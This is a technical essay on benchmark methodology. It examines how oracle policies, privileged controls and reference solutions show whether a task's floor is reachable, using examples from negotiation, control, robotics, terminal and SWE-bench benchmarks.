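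AquaMend's evaluation includes two reference policies, an oracle with access to the true set of failed beliefs and Exact Adaptive, which searches the full decision tree using only public evidence and so gives the best result possible without the hidden facts. The gap between a method and Exact Adaptive shows how much a better method could gain, while the gap to the oracle also includes the penalty for not having the hidden facts. The difference between the two references measures that penalty only if the oracle uses its facts in the best way.

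The oracle in TERMS-Bench sees information that agents must infer. Agents bargain with a simulated counterpart that has a private price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance. At each step the counterpart also has a tone and a posture, such as holding firm or applying pressure, which another language model turns into a written message. Agents see the prices and the messages. For the oracle, Zhang and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy that sees the prices and, instead of the messages, the tone and posture directly. They describe its score as an upper bound on what an agent can achieve, because agents must work out the tone and posture from the text. The best two agents, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 77% and 76% of the oracle's score.

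The remaining quarter is therefore the most that a better agent could gain, and some of it may be out of reach. How much is out of reach depends on how well a careful reader could infer the tone and posture from the messages. In three of the six kinds of counterpart, the tone and posture never change, so seeing them directly gives the oracle no advantage. But the oracle starts with the right odds for each kind of counterpart, while the agents do not know which kind they face. It also has an exact model of how the counterpart bargains, though that is prior knowledge rather than an observation.

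Zhang and colleagues examined the gap further by giving agents extra information. In one condition, the agent received the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's private traits. In another, it received the traits themselves. For Claude Opus 4.6, the probabilities closed 18% of the gap to the oracle, and the traits closed a further 53%. The remaining 29% came from failing to act well on full information. GPT-4o-mini had a much larger gap, and 98% of it remained even when the agent received the traits.

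The oracle also has to infer the private traits, so the 53% is not a penalty for missing information. An agent that closes the gap only after learning the traits may be bad at deciding under uncertainty, in which case a better agent could close it without being told them.

Claude Opus 4.7 beat the oracle once it had the traits. Zhang and colleagues point out that the oracle is only approximately optimal because it works on a coarse grid of possible traits and prices. The model could also have won simply because the traits gave it information that the oracle lacks. The oracle's score is an upper bound only for agents that see just prices and messages, and even for them the grid makes the bound approximate.

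### The value of a hidden fact depends on the actions

A hidden fact matters only if the learner can do something with it. If the server's only working command restarts everything, a script that knows the fault does no better than one that doesn't. If the learner in the two-door task may open both doors, the information penalty disappears. A benchmark author who compares a privileged control with an uninformed one may therefore find almost no difference and wrongly conclude that the hidden fact is unimportant.

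Alzahrani found this in a simulated market with ten assets. The market moves between three hidden regimes: a rising market, stagnation and crisis. An agent adjusts its holdings once a month without seeing the regime. The simulator records the regime, so Alzahrani could test reference policies that were given it. He compared their Sharpe ratios (average return relative to how much returns fluctuate) over 24 simulated histories.

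| Reference policy | Knows the regime | What it may hold | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blend | No | One constant mix of two standard portfolios | 0.78 |
| Switching | Yes | Either of the two portfolios at a time | 0.84 |
| Regime weights | Yes | A separate set of asset weights for each regime | 1.06 |
| Best path in hindsight | Yes | The best sequence of weights after the fact | 1.28 |

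Both policies had the same perfect information about the regime. The policy that could only switch between the two portfolios appeared to gain 0.07 from it, with a margin of error of 0.08, so the true gain could be zero. The policy that could choose separate weights for each regime gained 0.28 over the fixed blend, with the same margin of error. A researcher who had tested only the switching policy might have concluded that predicting the regime would help little.

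Neither figure isolates the value of the information, though. The fixed blend can mix only two portfolios, while the policy with regime weights can choose its holdings asset by asset, so part of the 0.28 may come from that wider choice. The 0.07 reflects both a gain in information and a loss of options, because the switching policy knows the regime but cannot mix the two portfolios as the fixed blend can. Measuring the value of knowing the regime would require comparing two policies that have the same choices and differ only in whether they know the regime.

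For the same reason, a control needs the same available actions as the learner, as well as the same observations. A script that reads only the learner's output but can write directly to the shop's database might repair faults that the learner cannot. Its pass would show only that the floor is reachable with database access.

Alzahrani calls the audit's policy with regime weights a reference, not an upper bound, because another method outperformed it. In a separate test on ten simulated histories, the policy reached 1.02, while the agent's own portfolio optimizer reached 1.14 when given a clean sample of past returns from the current regime. Both used the true regime, but the regime weights came from a simpler model of risk.

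### Objections to matching the observations

There is often a good reason to hide a fact from the learner. On the failed server, finding the fault is the skill under test, so the benchmark shouldn't provide a diagnosis. But a control that is told the fault is less useful for the same reason. Like the CDC's finished RNA, it skips a stage that needs testing, so a benchmark that tests diagnosis needs a control that finds the fault itself.

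The harder cases are those where it is unclear whether an agent could find the fact at all. In TERMS-Bench, we can reasonably expect a good negotiator to notice a hostile tone, but the oracle would know the tone even if a message expressed it too faintly for any reader to notice. One way to check is to ask people to guess the tone from the messages alone. Giving the reference policy the tone with the same error rate would then make its score a fairer target for the agents.

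Another objection is that an observation-matched control may be as hard to build as a solution to the task. This is often true of the best possible policy, because calculating it usually requires a compact summary of everything in the history that matters for future decisions. In the two-door task, the number of listens in favour of each door is enough. In the regulator with noisy sensors, the Kalman filter provides the summary. But Ouerdane and colleagues note that for a general system with a continuous hidden state, the summary is a probability distribution, which no finite list of numbers captures exactly.

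They solve this by working backwards, choosing the summary, the best policy and its value first and then constructing a task for which that policy is optimal. The learner sees only observations and rewards, and only the evaluator knows the solution. This gives an exact J*(observed), but it limits the benchmark to tasks designed around a known solution. The paper acknowledges that its simplest construction does not resemble any natural physical process. A benchmark of server repairs or negotiations in plain language can't currently be built this way.

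A control only needs to reach the floor, and an author can often write a crude policy that does. In the server task, a script that tries four diagnostic commands in a fixed order is easy to write, even if a model that could repair any server is not. The author can spend weeks preparing the script, as long as it stays within the learner's budget during the run. If nobody can find a person or program that reaches the floor using only the learner's observations, then nobody knows whether the floor is reachable with that information.

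The best argument for privileged controls is that they are easy to run and catch many faults. If a script with the correct answer fails, the script, the environment or the verifier is broken, and there is little point in testing a learner until someone has found out which. An author can run such a script on every task after every change. This use is compatible with the case for matched observations. A privileged run tests whether the environment starts, the repair works and the verifier accepts a correct result, all of which a learner needs.

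Privileged runs can also locate a fault inside a complex agent. Alzahrani's investment agent estimates the regime, generates possible future returns, and then chooses a portfolio. Replacing the generator's output with clean past returns from the true regime raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.47 to 1.14, which showed that the generator was a weak point. An observation-matched control would have had to estimate the regime too, so it could not have separated the generator's errors from the estimator's as cleanly.

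A privileged run that makes no difference is harder to interpret. When Alzahrani gave the same generator the true regime instead of the agent's estimate, the Sharpe ratio rose by only 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.15, even though the estimates were poor. The generator reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between rising markets and crises, so it lost most of the information it received. Alzahrani therefore leaves open whether better estimates would help, since a generator that doesn't use its input would hide any benefit.

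## What a control knows before it starts

A control can receive the same observations as the learner and still start with much more information about the task. For example, the script that repairs the failed server runs four diagnostic commands in a fixed order and reads the same output as the learner. But its author wrote the list of possible faults into it, while the learner knows only that the shop has stopped responding. A control's prior knowledge consists of the facts its author builds into it before the run, which may include the task's rules, a planner's settings or a list of possibilities to check.

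The attainable value J*(I,A) doesn't reflect this difference because it covers every policy that uses only the learner's observations, including ones nobody would think to write without knowing the rules. A pass by an observation-matched control therefore shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that a learner could come up with one.

### The same symbols, different knowledge

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies this difference with small control problems based on finite automata. Each automaton has a few states and a fixed table that gives the next state for each current state and incoming symbol. An episode is a string of symbols. At each step, there is a one-half chance that the agent gets to choose the symbol; otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it gets to choose at the current step, and how many steps remain, but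 never the state. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

In the parity problem, the symbols are 0s and 1s, and the agent wins if the number of 1s is even at the end. The hidden state is whether the count so far is even or odd. Anyone who knows this rule can track the state from the visible symbols, so a policy that reads the state directly has no advantage, and the information penalty is zero. But the agent isn't given the rule, so it has to discover from its wins and losses that the number of 1s matters.

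Because Allchin knows each automaton, the best possible score follows exactly from working backwards. Let V(q,r) be the chance of winning from state q with r steps left under the best play, and let δ(q,a) be the state that follows q after symbol a. With no steps left, V is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. With steps left,

V(q,r) = ½ max V(δ(q,a), r−1) + ½ mean V(δ(q,a), r−1),

where the maximum and the mean run over the possible symbols a.

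In parity with one step left, the agent always wins if the step is its own and wins half the time if it isn't. V is therefore 75%, whether the count is even or odd. So earlier choices don't matter to a player who keeps count, and the best score is 75% for strings of any length. A script of a few lines reaches that score by counting the 1s and choosing the right symbol at the end. Random play wins 50% of the time.

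Allchin trained small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, on the same problem. With A2C, a simple training method, the networks played no better than chance after nearly a million practice episodes. With PPO, a stronger method, they averaged about 80% of the best possible score, or a success rate of about 60%. If the floor were a 70% success rate, the counting script would clear it and the average trained agent would not, although both see the same symbols.

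The network could keep the count. When Allchin trained it on the correct state at each step, it predicted the state with 100% accuracy, even on strings four times as long as those in training. The difficulty was in learning from the reward alone. A single random symbol makes the count equally likely to be even or odd, so if an agent doesn't yet respond to the symbols, a win gives it no information about any choice it made before that symbol. Allchin proves a general form of this result but offers it only as a possible explanation for the difficulty, because it need not apply to an agent that responds to later symbols.

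An extra observation can help a learner even if it is worthless to a control. On a similar problem with five states, Allchin added a stream of symbols, each with a 10% chance of revealing the current state. A script written with knowledge of the automaton would gain nothing from them. Agents trained with the symbols reached 90% of the best possible score, compared with 50% and 72% in two sets of runs without them. A benchmark author who tested the symbols on such a script would wrongly conclude that learners don't need them.

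An author can sometimes predict which tasks will be hard to learn. In parity, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so the automaton never loses information about its earlier state. Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated automata, 103 of which had this property. The trained network fell short of a set standard for tracking the state in 86 of those 103, compared with 20 of the other 50. A script with the automaton's table could have played perfectly on all 153.

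### From no knowledge to a list of nine

Prior knowledge comes in degrees. *ActionShift* (Attri, 2026), an unreviewed single-author preprint, gives a measured example from robot control. It takes policies that already control a simulated robot arm well and hides the interface between the policy and the arm. The hidden interface may swap the channels that move the hand along different axes, reverse or rescale them, delay commands, or exchange the commands that open and close the gripper. The policy still receives observations of the arm and the objects, but its commands no longer have the effects they had in training.

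In the PickCube task, the arm has to grasp a cube and lift it to a target. Attri compared controllers with different knowledge of the interface. Those with partial knowledge made a few small test movements, observed the results and updated the probability of each possible interface.

| What the controller knows about the interface | Success on PickCube |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| The grammar: which features can vary, and how | 45.8% |
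| A list of nine candidate interfaces | 98.7% |
| The actual interface | 100% |

Only the last controller receives the hidden fact itself. The difference between 45.8% and 98.7% comes from the information the two controllers had beforehand, since both could make the same test movements.

A list of nine candidates gives the controller a lot of information. A robot hand can move in six ways, three for position and three for rotation. If any channel can control any of these movements in either direction, there are 720 × 64 = 46,080 combinations, before counting scales and delays. The list can also provide information that the test movements don't. For example, these movements don't open or close the gripper, so they can't show directly whether its commands are swapped. But if every candidate that fits the observed movements has the same gripper setting, the list determines that setting.

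Much of the grammar-based controller's shortfall did concern the gripper. When Attri added the position of the gripper's fingers to the controller's evidence, its success rate rose from 45.8% to 71.5%. The lower rate was therefore a limit of that controller, not of what the grammar makes possible. Attri typically ran 600 episodes per score in the main comparison, but with only two hidden interfaces, so other interfaces could produce a different pattern.

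Networks that had to learn to recognize the interface did far worse, succeeding in at most 1.5% of episodes even when they could make test movements. Attri explains that six test pulses provide too few measurements to work out the whole mapping from scratch, but enough to choose between a few known possibilities. The controller with nine candidates shows that a 90% floor is reachable from the observations, but not that a learner without the list of candidates could be expected to reach it.

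### Informed controls that fail

A control with plenty of information can also do badly. When Attri delayed every command by two to four steps, the control that knew the interface succeeded in only 2.7% of PickCube episodes. It used a policy that had trained without delays, so it kept reacting to observations that didn't yet show the effects of its previous commands.

Attri then trained a new policy with random delays and its last four actions as an extra input. This policy succeeded in 52.8% of episodes when it was told the interface, and in 36% when it had to identify the interface from the list of candidates. Even the lower rate was far above that of the older policy, which had been told the interface. A benchmark author who set a 30% floor and relied on the older control would have discarded a feasible task.

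The informed control never succeeded under delay on another task, StackCube, and this failure remains unexplained. Attri reports results for the delay-aware policy only on PickCube and PushCube, and nobody knows whether a better policy could succeed on StackCube.

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) is another case where the control has the crucial fact but uses it poorly. The agent gets a row of 32 cells, each containing 0 or 1, and has 32 steps to turn them all to 0. At each step it flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates the whole row. Each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 256 possible rules. The rule stays the same during an episode but changes between episodes, and the main test uses rules that never appeared in training.

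The informed control is a planner that knows the true rule. At each step it simulates 512 random sequences of eight actions and carries out the first action of the best one. It succeeded in 18.7% of episodes. Pan also tested a controller that doesn't know the rule but starts with a list of candidates. It lowers the probability of any candidate that predicts the wrong row, and chooses actions that should bring the row closer to the goal or narrow down the candidates. It succeeded in 20.15% of episodes on the held-out rules.

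How much this controller knew depends on which rules were on its list. Pan ran it with a list of the training rules and with a list of all the rules, but does not say which produced the 20.15%. The list of training rules never included the correct rule for a held-out test, so the controller had to use an approximation. With the list of all the rules, the controller could usually find the correct one almost at once. A random row of 32 cells contains all eight patterns more than 80% of the time, so a single update usually reveals the whole rule to anyone who knows what kind of rule it is.

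The trained agents in the main comparison succeeded in 3.6% to 5.6% of episodes on the held-out rules. They observed the same rows as the controller that tracked candidates, but they were not told that the updates depended on patterns of three cells. Most of them also chose each action using only the current row and the time, whereas the controller used the history of how earlier rows had changed.

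Pan rightly warns that the planner's 18.7% is a reference for a particular planning budget, not an upper limit. Such a planner can fall far below the limit. In a smaller version with 16 cells, it succeeded in 10% and 5% of episodes on two of the hardest rules, with 20 episodes per rule. Agents trained on each of those rules alone, which inferred a summary of the rule from recent steps, succeeded in 95% and 94%. The planner knew the rule exactly, but its random sequences seldom included a good plan.

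Pan also reports a search that found solutions for 100% of the rules it covered, using 16 cells and 16 steps. The main benchmark has 32 cells and 32 steps, so this result doesn't show that its tasks are solvable. The figure also can't apply to all 256 rules with the all-zero goal, because rule 255 turns every cell to 1 whatever its neighbours are, and a row of any length can therefore never become all zeros. The search must have left that rule out, used another goal, or defined solvability differently.

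### Reachable and learnable

A floor is reachable if some policy with the learner's observations and actions attains it. It is learnable for a particular learner if that learner can find such a policy within its training or exploration budget, given what it already knows, so a floor that is reachable for all learners can still be learnable for very few of them.

Suppose a lock opens after the right sequence of 20 presses, each on a left or a right button. The sequence never changes, and the lock shows nothing until all 20 presses are over. A script with the sequence written into it opens the lock every time, so the attainable value for this lock is 100%. The script needs no observations, so it has no more of them than the learner does.

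A learner that doesn't know the sequence faces 2^20 (1,048,576) possibilities. If it tries 10,000 random sequences, its chance of opening the lock at least once is 1 − (1 − 2^−20)^10,000, or about 0.95%. A cleverer method hardly helps, because even 10,000 different sequences cover less than 1% of the possibilities.

Now suppose the lock beeps at the first wrong press. After a beep, the learner knows that the other button was correct at that step. Each failed attempt therefore reveals at least one more correct press, so the learner opens the lock after at most 20 failures. The beep doesn't change the attainable value, because the script could already open the lock every time. But it reduces the search from hundreds of thousands of attempts to about a dozen.

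The six-digit code changed on every run, so the floor could not be reached. When the code stays the same, the only difficulty is finding the right policy.

In a theoretical study of robot controllers, *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) similarly distinguishes the class of policies a controller can represent from the information a learner has for choosing one of them. Yu constructs a family of two-action tasks in which any learner that only studies recordings will choose badly in at least one task, but a learner that may try one informative action can choose correctly in all of them.

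For example, suppose a set of recordings shows a person always pressing the left button and earning one point. The right button earns two points on some machines and none on others. The recordings look the same for both kinds of machine, so no learner can tell from them which button to press, no matter how many recordings it has. Pressing the right button once would show which kind of machine it is, and the best policy for each kind is trivial to write down.

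### Drag on a spinning cylinder

Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Using reinforcement learning to probe the role of feedback in skill acquisition*, show that the same difference arises in a physical system. They placed a cylinder in a tabletop water channel and let a learning agent control the speed and direction of its spin. The agent had to increase the water's drag on the cylinder in one task and reduce it in the other. It could change the speed 30 times a second and trained for 60 one-minute episodes, using DreamerV3, a general-purpose learning algorithm, with its default settings.

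Every agent in the main comparison observed the drag, its last command and the motor's measured speed. Half of them also received a map of the flow around the cylinder. The map came from a camera that tracked tiny glass spheres in the water under laser light. Terpin and D'Andrea repeated the training ten times for each combination of task and observations.

Terpin and D'Andrea also needed to know what scores were possible. Earlier studies had found that turning a cylinder back and forth in a simple repeating wave can work well, so they tested 129 constant speeds and sine waves, with three trials of each. The waves they chose as references raised drag by 26.6% and lowered it by 29.7%, without feedback from the water.

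| Task | Flow map during training | Average final change in drag | Runs that reached 80% of the reference change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase drag | Yes | +25.5% | 10 of 10 |
| Increase drag | No | +1.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Reduce drag | Yes | −32.4% | 10 of 10 |
| Reduce drag | No | −31.4% | 10 of 10 |

The flow map made little difference to the final result when the goal was to reduce drag, although agents without it took about twice as long to reach the 80% mark. When the goal was to increase drag, only agents with the map found a good policy. Terpin and D'Andrea also tried three other training setups without the map, running each three times for 30 minutes and extending one run to ten hours, but none found a good policy.

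Next, they checked whether a successful agent still needed its observations. They recorded the commands of agents that had the flow map, at 60 points in each of three training runs per task, and replayed each recording five times with no feedback. The replays performed almost as well as the agents had, with a modest loss in the task of increasing drag. An agent therefore needed the flow map to discover a good sequence of commands, but not to carry it out.

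The likely reason is that early rewards discourage the right commands when the goal is to increase drag and encourage them when the goal is to reduce it. In 96% of the episodes in which an agent achieved a lasting increase, drag fell first. Terpin and D'Andrea note that this pattern doesn't prove the cause of the difference.

The replay is good evidence that a floor of a 20% increase in drag can be reached with the restricted observations, since it uses none of them. The evidence covers only similar conditions, because Terpin and D'Andrea let the water settle before each trial and have not tested whether a replay still works if the flow is disturbed. The replay also doesn't show whether an agent could learn the task without the flow map, because the replayed commands came from an agent that had the map.

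The sine-wave reference supports a stronger conclusion, that a learner can learn to increase drag from the restricted observations if it already knows to try sine waves at the highest permitted speed of rotation. The best results came at that speed, and the scan included 30 frequencies there. The learner could test each frequency for one minute, read the drag and keep the best. This would take 30 episodes, half of the training budget, and wouldn't require the flow map.

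### How much may a fair control know?

Every useful control relies on prior knowledge. Even the simplest diagnostic script for the failed server depends on the knowledge that a full disk can stop a shop from working and that a certain command shows free disk space. A language model also knows such things, so a control limited to what an untrained network knows would set too low a standard for the model. But the script may assume too much for an agent that learns only from rewards.

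The list of four faults is more problematic because it is specific to this benchmark. Suppose an engineer who hasn't seen the list would consider 20 faults, and that it still takes one command to check a fault and two to repair it. With a budget of 30 commands, the engineer can check 19 faults and then make the repair, using 21 commands. With a budget of five, the engineer can check only three faults before the repair. Checking three at random finds the right one 15% of the time, and guessing among the other 17 when those checks fail raises the success rate to 20%. The script that has the list still repairs every server. Five commands are therefore a fair budget for a high floor only if the instruction names the four faults.

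A real engineer or a good language model would start with common causes, such as a full disk, and do better than 20%. But this is general knowledge about servers, which is part of the skill the benchmark means to test. A reasonable standard is that a control may use anything a competent person in the field could know without having seen the benchmark. This standard allows the diagnostic commands but not the list of four. In the drag task, it allows sine waves if the learner is supposed to know the field, because the idea is in the published literature, but it doesn't allow the best frequency for this particular channel.

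The standard is less clear for the grammar in Attri's benchmark. An experienced robotics engineer knows that channels can be swapped or reversed, because people handle these differences when combining data from different robots. But the engineer wouldn't know which scales and delays Attri allowed. An author can run the control with different amounts of knowledge, as Attri did, and report the least knowledge with which it clears the floor.

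Another solution is to give the learner the same facts. If the instruction lists the four faults or the nine interfaces, the control no longer has an advantage. This is the simplest remedy when the facts are incidental to the skill being tested. But if working out the possibilities is part of the task, listing them can defeat the benchmark's purpose, just as supplying the diagnosis would.

A control can take weeks to prepare and still show that a floor is reachable. But if it is meant to show that a learner could discover the method for itself, any trials on the task during those weeks count as training. The search for the sine-wave references took 387 one-minute trials, more than six times the agents' 60 episodes, so the references alone don't show that the task can be learned in an hour. The shorter search over 30 frequencies does show this for a learner that knows to try those frequencies.

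A ready-made language model often gets no training on the task, so it matters whether the model already knows what the control's author knew or can find it out during the run. The author can't tell this from the observations, and two models may differ in what they know. One may even have seen the benchmark's solutions, in which case its success shows that the floor is reachable but gives little evidence that it could solve a new task of the same kind.

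An author who suspects a model failed because it lacked some knowledge can add that knowledge to the prompt and test again. If the model passes, the missing knowledge was at least part of the problem. If it still fails, as models did on the Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm in the prompt, missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

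## Reference solutions in coding and terminal benchmarks

Coding and terminal benchmarks usually use a reference solution as the control. The task's author writes it as a script or takes it from the software project that supplied the problem. Whoever wrote the solution knew more than the agent will, including what was broken, how to fix it, and often what the tests check. What a passing reference solution proves depends on how much of that knowledge went into it.

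### How a reference solution runs

Harbor's *Task Structure* describes how to check a task in its format using a reference solution. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, where a language-model agent normally does the work. To check the task, the author instead runs a program called the Oracle agent, which copies the solution folder into the container and executes a script named solve.sh. Harbor then copies in the test folder and runs the tests on the result. A language-model agent's work goes through the same tests, but that agent never receives the solution folder.

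When the reference solution passes, it shows that the environment works and that the verifier accepts at least one finished state. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a review guide for tasks of this kind, requires the reference solution to pass and an empty control to fail. The common problems it lists include reference runs that fail because a dependency is missing and empty runs that pass because the author hasn't called the tests properly.

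When the reference solution passes, that doesn't show that the verifier accepts other correct solutions. Bercovich's *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline that predates *Good Benchmarks*, gives the example of a task about Linux file permissions. Some of the task's tests checked whether the right people could perform the right operations. Others compared the permission settings directly, and might reject settings that differ from the author's but have the same effect. The reference solution can't reveal this problem, because it produces exactly the author's settings.

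A single passing run also doesn't show how often the solution would pass. Bercovich ran his own task on word2vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers, 25 times. A good model should answer "queen minus woman plus man" with "king". "King" was always among the top 75 answers, but its rank varied from 1 to 40. If the floor were a top-ten rank, the same solution could pass on one run and fail on the next.

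Finally, solve.sh doesn't use the task's instruction, so the reference run would pass even if the instruction were blank. Bercovich reports that many task authors start with a prompt that works and remove words until models fail. Any of those deletions may remove a fact the learner needs, and the reference run would not detect the loss.

### The agent's information

*Good Benchmarks* requires that the environment contain everything the agent needs and that the reference solution work from the same information. A reference solution that follows this rule is an observation-matched control.

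The encryption task's solution breaks this rule because it already has the key, as does the login script with the six-digit code written into it. If the author has left the key in an old backup, a solution that searches the machine and finds it there would follow the rule.

Bercovich's Windows XP installation task handles a similar problem well. The installer needs a licence key, and the task instruction names a program in the environment that returns the key. A solution that calls this program therefore uses only what the agent also has.

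Prior knowledge can enter a solution in less obvious ways. In another of Bercovich's examples, a solution corrects misspelt invoice data using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. The script reads the same invoices as the agent, but its author chose the method already knowing the typos and the answers. The author could just as easily have chosen typos that this method would miss. A limit of two changes matches "Micheal" to "Michael" but not "Intl. Paper" to "International Paper".

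For diagnostic tasks, Bercovich asks authors whether they can add commands that would reveal the fault before the repair. This helps only partly, because a script can check the disk and then delete the old logs regardless of the result. The added command shows that the fault could be found, but not that someone who didn't already know about it would have looked there. A reviewer should therefore check whether the repair depends on what the commands print.

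A hardcoded solution doesn't show whether a task is fair. Bercovich lists hardcoded answers and privileged information as warning signs, but adds that no single sign disqualifies a task. This is softer than his rule, but reasonable, because the task's author may have left the search out of the solution only to save time. In that case, a learner can still find everything it needs.

Bercovich states the rule more clearly than Terminal-Bench's older guidance does. Terminal-Bench's *Contributing* says that people, not AI tools, should write the solutions, and that each task should have a well-defined final state that passes all the tests. It doesn't limit what information the solution may use. The Terminal-Bench tutorial says hard tasks are welcome if they are feasible, meaning that their tests are specific to the task and not overfitted to the reference solution. This condition applies only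 to the verifier, so a task can meet it even if the agent isn't given a fact it needs.

Bercovich presents his earlier guideline as personal opinion. He quotes the official Terminal-Bench 3 rubric on matters such as difficulty and the use of language models as judges, but states the rule about information in his own words. The rule still has some standing because he is a senior reviewer for version 3.0, and Terminal-Bench's website includes his shorter essay. *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* warns against instructions that hide assumptions only the author knows. Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 3.0 also says that domain experts check that the instruction and the verifier agree. But a reference solution written under the older guide could satisfy every stated requirement and still contain the answer.

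### What ContractBench's scripts know

*ContractBench* tests whether agents can use items such as download links and login tokens before a deadline and pass them on without changing a character. Each task runs a small web server with a simulated clock, and the verifier reads the server's log. The reference solutions passed all 330 runs, on ten generated versions of each of the 33 tasks, so the paper calls every task "provably solvable". Whether these runs show that an agent could also solve the tasks depends on the information available to the reference solutions.

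The ten versions differ in the content of the tokens, the order of the resources and small details of timing, which rules out a script that replays fixed answers. Suppose a server issues three links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. Downloading them in order of expiry works, because the downloads start at 0, 8 and 16 seconds. In the opposite order, the 10-second link expires before its download starts. If the links arrive in a different order each time, a script with a fixed order will sometimes fail. A script that passes every version must therefore read the links and their deadlines from the server, as an agent would, unless it can work them out from the seed that generated the version.

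The versions of a task share the same protocol, including which address to call first, which fields a request needs and how long to wait after a refusal. The script writers could also consult the server's code and the verifier, while the agent sees only the instruction and the server's responses. If a necessary rule appears in neither of these, the script will pass every version, but an agent can pass only by guessing the rule or already knowing it.

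The script also needs to use the same tools as the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a link has a 256-character query string, but the agent's tool accepts only 200 characters. An agent can work around this by storing the link on the server and submitting a short code that stands for it. A script that contacted the server directly would bypass the 200-character limit, so its success wouldn't show that the workaround was available.

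The models' own results resolve these doubts for most of the tasks. In the paper, 14 models ran each task three times, and for 29 of the 33 tasks at least one run succeeded using only what an agent receives. One of those 29, a task about waiting between retries, had only one pass in 42 runs, so the evidence for it is thin. No model passed the remaining four tasks, so only the reference solutions support the claim that they are feasible.

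One of those four tasks requires the agent to recall an 8,192-byte link from earlier in the conversation. The paper attributes the failures to an architectural limit on how precisely models can preserve text in their context. A script keeps the link in a variable, so its success can't show whether a model could reproduce the link. If the agent's tools allow it to save the link to a file, it may not need to reproduce it. A control that completed the task this way, using only the agent's tools, would show that the floor is reachable and that the models had overlooked a method. Without such a control, the zeros could reflect a limit of the models or of the setup.

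Another difference is that agents have a real-time limit of 600 seconds per run, including the model's thinking time, although the scripts and the agents share the simulated clock. The paper acknowledges that it has no human baseline. For the four tasks that no model passed, one person succeeding with only the instruction and the server's responses would be better evidence than another 330 runs of the scripts.

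### SWE-bench and the original patch

SWE-bench uses the same kind of control on a much larger scale. Its tasks come from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the code change that resolved it. The learner receives the issue and the code from before the change. The verifier then runs tests that should fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, along with tests that should pass both before and after, to show that nothing else has broken. The reference solution is the original change, often called the gold patch.

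SWE-bench Verified received a "yes" on item T.9 of Zhu and colleagues' checklist because the reference patch for each task passes the tests. But the project's developers wrote those tests to check that patch. If the patch adds a new function and the tests call it by name, an agent that fixes the bug but gives the function a different name will fail.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task where this happens, taken from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams of a program to show the types written next to function arguments. The original patch added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue doesn't mention. Without a function of that name, the tests stop with an import error before they examine any diagram.

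In another case, the original patch to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues in one function. The tests cover all three, but the benchmark's task describes only one. OpenAI found that models often fix that issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

### Two audits by OpenAI

In 2024, software engineers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers reviewed each problem independently. In the audit it published in February 2026, OpenAI examined the 138 of those 500 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

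They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the problem description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages cover only the problems that o3 didn't solve consistently, where flaws are likely to be concentrated. OpenAI found flaws in 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. Few of those are likely to have had an unreachable floor, since o3 could solve them, but some may have had tests that were too lenient.

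A learner's pass normally shows that a floor is reachable, but a model that remembers the solution is an exception, because it is in effect a privileged control. In the audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. Its pass therefore doesn't show that a learner could have got the name from the issue and the code.

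OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers its 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could access the code and run tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) and the second found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates about 30% are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed.

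"Broken" covers four main kinds of flaw, and the original patch passes in all of them.

| Flaw | What a learner with only the issue and the code can do | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Pass only by matching an unstated detail | Test the behaviour, or state the detail |
| Underspecified prompt | Pass only by guessing an unstated requirement | State the requirement, or drop its test |
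| Misleading prompt | Pass only by departing from the prompt | Correct the prompt |
| Low-coverage tests | Pass even with incomplete work | Add tests |

The first two leave out information, but supplying it isn't always the best fix. If a function's name is arbitrary, testing what the function does is better than adding the name to the instruction. A misleading prompt gives the learner false information. Low-coverage tests make the floor too low, which is the opposite of the other three's effect.

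Low coverage also accounts for much of the disagreement between the two reviews. The engineers identified it as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. If we count each task once, under its main flaw, and exclude those counted under low coverage, the engineers found about 25% of tasks broken and the agents about 23%. These figures are better estimates of how often the benchmark may fail correct work than the headline figure of 30%.

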